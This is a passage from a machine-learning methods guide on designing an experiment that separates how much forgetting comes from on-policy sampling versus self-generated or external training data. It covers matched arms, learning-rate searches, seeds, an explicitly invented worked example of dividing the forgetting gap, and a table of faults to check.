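A fixed quota removes this difference. The live run takes 100 prompts at a time, samples 500 outputs, and picks 100 of the correct ones at random for a single update. It then samples again from the updated model. Ten updates make one round, and every arm trains on 10,000 outputs in 100 updates. On average, one correct output takes about 3.3 attempts at a pass rate of 30% and 1.7 at 60%.

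Each group of prompts gives 150 correct outputs on average in the first round, so the quota of 100 leaves a margin for groups that give fewer. Choosing at random from all the correct outputs keeps the problems weighted as they are in REINFORCE.

The frozen arm needs 10,000 different outputs, or it will repeat some of them while the live run does not. Collecting them takes many attempts on hard problems. If A solves a problem 5% of the time and the live run used 12 correct outputs for it, the frozen arm needs about 240 attempts to match them. Problems that A never solves have to be left out of every arm, so the experiment can't measure any benefit from solving them later in training.

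Equal numbers of outputs can contain different numbers of tokens. If solutions in the live run grow from 200 to 260 tokens, that run trains on about 2.3 million tokens and the frozen arm on 2 million. Picking longer frozen solutions would close the gap but might change their content. A reasonable compromise is to match the numbers of updates and outputs exactly, keep token totals within about 5% of each other where possible, and report the totals.

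### Learning rates, seeds and tests

Each arm needs its own learning-rate search, because the same rate can produce steps of different sizes. Chen and colleagues list rates by model but don't give separate values for SFT and RL, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues searched five rates for each method. Trying five rates, each two or three times the previous one, would avoid the tenfold gap between rates in the Self-SFT test. The exact replay needs no search because it must use the live run's rate. Storing the weights in 32-bit precision prevents rounding from erasing small updates at the lowest rates.

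The experimenter then compares forgetting at a new-task accuracy chosen in advance, such as 55%, using checkpoints saved every ten updates. If an arm never reaches that accuracy, the experimenter should report this instead of extrapolating.

Each random seed needs a new live run with its own replays, frozen samples and external outputs, because replaying one record ten times would only repeat that record's peculiarities. Comparing two live runs with different seeds also shows how much on-policy training varies by chance. Li and colleagues use the KL between two such runs as a noise floor and express other differences as multiples of it.

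The out-of-distribution and forgetting tests and their scoring rules should be final before the first run. The forgetting tests should include both free-form and multiple-choice questions, and the scorer should count answers it can't parse separately from wrong ones. At 50% accuracy, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Choosing checkpoints on separate validation problems keeps the final tests independent of that choice.

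This experiment is practical with a small model. Testing five learning rates in each of the live, shuffled, frozen and external arms takes 20 runs per seed. The exact replay and the three extra runs for the crossed design bring the total to 24 per seed, or 72 for three seeds. With 1.5 billion parameters and 3 million training tokens per run, the gradient calculations for all 72 runs would take about five and a half hours at $10^{14}$ operations per second, plus time for sampling and testing.

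### Dividing a forgetting gap

Suppose that, at 55% accuracy on the new task, the external arm forgets 14 points on average, the frozen arm 8, the shuffled replay 5, and the live run and exact replay 3 each. These numbers are also invented. The 11-point gap between external outputs and live sampling divides as follows:

| Part of the gap | Contrast | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | 95% interval |
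|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | External − frozen | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Sampling date | Frozen − shuffled | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Order | Shuffled − exact replay | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | −1.7 to 5.7 |

If a study had only the external and live arms, a reader might credit on-policy sampling with all 11 points. Here, 6 points come from using the model's own outputs, which a laboratory could sample once before training. The other 5 depend on sampling throughout the run.

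The order effect is uncertain because three seeds give a wide interval that includes zero. Five seeds with the same mean and spread would narrow it to between 0.1 and 3.9 points. The division may also change with the learning rate or the target accuracy. Joshi and colleagues used gentler settings to remove most of the forgetting caused by external data, so the source effect in particular could shrink.

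### What can go wrong

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The record omits a batch or splits text into different tokens | The exact replay departs from the live run early |
| The sampler and trainer disagree | Their log-probabilities differ for the same tokens and weights, even though the exact replay works |
| The frozen arm repeats too few outputs | Its loss is much lower on those outputs than on unused ones from the same model |
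| The arms use different mixes of problems | The number of outputs per prompt differs between their records |
| Length matching selects odd external outputs | The external model gives the selected outputs lower probability per token than those it left out |
| The learning-rate search is too narrow | The best result is at the highest or lowest rate tested |
| Checkpoint B is generally more forgetful | It also forgets more on its own record |
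| Training damages the answer format | The share of unreadable answers rises |

Some of these faults can cancel out in the main result. For example, repeating outputs may make a frozen arm forget more, while its easier mix of problems makes it forget less. The experimenter should therefore check the records even when two arms score the same.
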